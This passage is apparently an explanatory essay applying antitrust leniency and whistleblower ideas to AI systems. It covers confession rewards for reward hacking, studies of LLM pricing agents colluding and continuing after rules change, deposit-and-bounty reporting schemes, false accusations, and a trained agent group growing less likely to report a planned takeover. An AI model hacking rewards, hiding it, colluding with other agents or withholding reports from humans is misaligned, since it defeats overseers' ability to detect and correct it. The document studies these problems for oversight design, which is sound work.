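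The third rule needs a better judge, however. If the judge accepted 70 percent of false confessions instead of 50, hacking and denying it would earn 1.05, more than either honest option. If the model kept its answer reward whatever it confessed, admitting the hack would still earn more than denying it, 1.4 against 1.2. Letting the model keep its gains therefore makes honest reporting possible with a weak judge, but it also rewards the hack.

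Developers can repair the exploited tests without taking back any reward, much as the FAA can change a dangerous procedure without punishing the pilot who reported it. The repair removes the shortcut from later training but doesn't undo what the model already learned from using it.

### Promises and past rewards

A person deciding whether to report a violation weighs a promise of leniency and may not believe it. Pilots sent few reports to the FAA's own programme in 1975 even though it offered immunity. Training works even if the model doesn't believe the promise, because the algorithm reinforces whatever has scored well, whether or not anyone told the model about the reward. For the same reason, promising leniency in the prompt won't make up for a judge that consistently scores admissions low.

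A promise or a threat can still affect a model that reasons about what it reads. Researchers have studied this with groups of pricing and production agents, without retraining the underlying models. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two language models ran competing firms that each chose how much of two products to make. The models could collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three sets of rules.

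With no rules against collusion, 50 percent of markets ended in severe collusion. With a written ban in the prompt, the figure was 44.4 percent, and average collusion rose for one model, GPT-5 Mini. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of markets when an automatic monitor checked for signs of market division and imposed fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profits, and each firm received notices about its status.

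The third set combined notices with actual fines, so the experiment doesn't show how well a believable threat would work alone. The firms also had no way to report themselves, so the result supports the enforcement that leniency depends on but doesn't test leniency itself.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a similar difference between warning agents and penalizing them. A warning in the prompt reduced prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, even under the instructions that had produced the highest prices.

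Announcing a change may also do little once agents have settled into a habit. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had colluded for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told them it had. An agent also kept colluding after the researchers replaced its partner. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but agents that kept part of their memory often continued. A company's lawyers would reassess its options as soon as an authority changed its leniency policy, but these agents seem to have followed their own history more than the new rule.

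### Immunity for the first agent to report

A reward for reporting first has no role when one model reports on its own work, but it could matter in a group of agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes giving immunity to the first agent that breaks from a collusive pattern and hands over its logs. That agent would keep or even increase its earnings, while the others would face penalties. Agents that reported later or left things out would receive smaller benefits.

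The proposal combines the American race for immunity with something like the European sliding scale. Idowu and colleagues also suggest adding agents used only to find collusion, and offering bounties to ordinary agents that report their peers.

In 2023, Banerjee proposed a related rule that protects an agent from retaliation. Suppose two sellers' pricing agents both charge 10, and one cuts its price to 8. If the other retaliates by charging 6, the platform reimburses the seller that charged 8 for its lost revenue. Retaliation then no longer hurts the agent that cut its price first, so each agent has a reason to do so. In theory, the platform never has to pay, because the promise alone is enough to end the high prices.

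The mapping paper does not test whether AI agents would respond to any of these leniency rules. It cites a simulation in which penalties reduced collusion between pricing algorithms, but that simulation did not include immunity for reporting.

Idowu and colleagues also point out that a developer can copy, reset or slightly change an agent at almost no cost. Immunity from future punishment is worth little to an agent that can return under a new identity with a clean record, a problem that rarely arises with companies.

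### A test of rewards for reporting

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested a scheme close to leniency. In a simulation, ten agents shared out tasks worth 100 each, and between two and five of them could collude by monopolising tasks or blocking the others. Every agent paid a deposit on joining. The first to make a valid report received the other colluders' deposits, so with deposits of 1,000, an agent that exposed four partners gained 4,000.

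The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With no deposit, all the agents colluded. At the least random setting, a deposit of 1,000 was enough to stop Gemini from colluding, while DeepSeek needed 2,000.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the reward for reporting, because a larger deposit deters collusion in the same way as a larger fine. Removing one part of the scheme at a time gives a better comparison. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised GPT's collusion rate from 53 to 67 percent. With a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's from 63 to 85 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the second result to the agents' fear of retaliation, which would be similar to pilots' reluctance to give their names to the FAA.

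The main simulations measured what happened after a report. They did not establish how often agents would choose to make one, because each condition had a set number of reporters, either one truthful agent or one truthful agent and two false accusers. The researchers changed the agents' instructions and payoffs but did not train the models, so the results cannot show what models would learn from being rewarded for reporting.

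The scheme also offers no reward once the collusion has begun to cause damage. This prevents agents from profiting from the collusion and then collecting the reward, but it also gives them no reason to reveal collusion that is already causing damage. The US Antitrust Division still offers leniency at that stage.

### Training a group that shares one reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a group of agents in *Avalon-M1* but did not reward reporting. One agent acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists. All of them ran on the same 120-billion-parameter model, and in training every agent received the same score for the group's result.

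The researchers tested the agents at several points during training. The agents almost always refused to cause harm, and at least 99 percent of those asked to sign a doctored safety report refused every time. But the agents became less likely to tell humans about a planned takeover or a cyberattack. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell during training and then recovered.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because it earned no reward, but they did not isolate the cause. The repeated trainings by Feng and colleagues suggest that behaviour the reward ignores can drift in either direction. Reporting may therefore have drifted downward, and training the group again might produce a different pattern.

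Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting to humans. A score shared by the whole group could encourage reporting, but it couldn't create a race to report first, because the first agent to report would earn as much as the agents it exposed. Copying antitrust leniency would require a separate reward for each agent.

### False accusations

An agent rewarded for exposing other agents may accuse innocent ones. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could file false reports against competitors, and that these reports may be hard to check. A human whistleblower can hand over emails, while an agent may offer only a summary or an estimate of how likely collusion is.

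Some false accusations would be honest mistakes. Under the proposed bounty scheme, an agent could report another for behaviour that would be unlikely if the two were competing. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs of agents are colluding, and a test for such behaviour flags 90 percent of those pairs and 5 percent of the innocent ones. It would flag 18 guilty pairs and 49 innocent ones, so only about 27 percent of the accusations would be true. Agents built on the same model could be especially easy to accuse wrongly, because they may make similar choices without coordinating.

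Liu and colleagues discourage false reports by taking a deposit from the accuser and returning it only if the report proves valid. The system's manager checks whether the accused agents go on to do what the report described. In the simulations, the manager accepted only the true reports, and false accusers ended up with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest agents.

They argue that a large enough deposit makes false accusations unprofitable. But in their scheme the reward for a report grows with the deposit, so a larger deposit does not change how often a lie must be believed to be profitable. An agent that falsely accuses one other agent gains on average if the manager believes it more than half the time. An agent that accuses four at once gains if the manager believes it more than 20 percent of the time. Honest agents are therefore protected mainly by the manager's ability to reject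 false reports. That ability may be weaker outside a simulation, where, for example, a robot can block another's path without having agreed to do so.

Agents may also charge high prices with no agreement to report. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined simple learning agents whose prices had settled above the competitive level. The agents seemed to punish rivals for cutting prices, but they reacted the same way when a rival raised its price. When they faced an opponent that did punish price cuts, they undercut it anyway, so the threat of retaliation that normally holds a cartel together did not deter them.

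*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) compared language models trained to set prices against different rivals. Two kinds of training produced equally high profits when the agents played against copies of themselves, but only agents trained against a rival that cheated learned to protect those profits by punishing price cuts, and only in four of nine training runs.

These agents can produce the same prices with or without an agreement to confess, just as the two cement producers' matching prices may or may not come from a secret dinner. A developer who rewarded the agents for reporting an agreement that never existed could teach them to invent one. Penalties tied to the high prices themselves, like the damages in Garra's experiment, don't depend on a confession.
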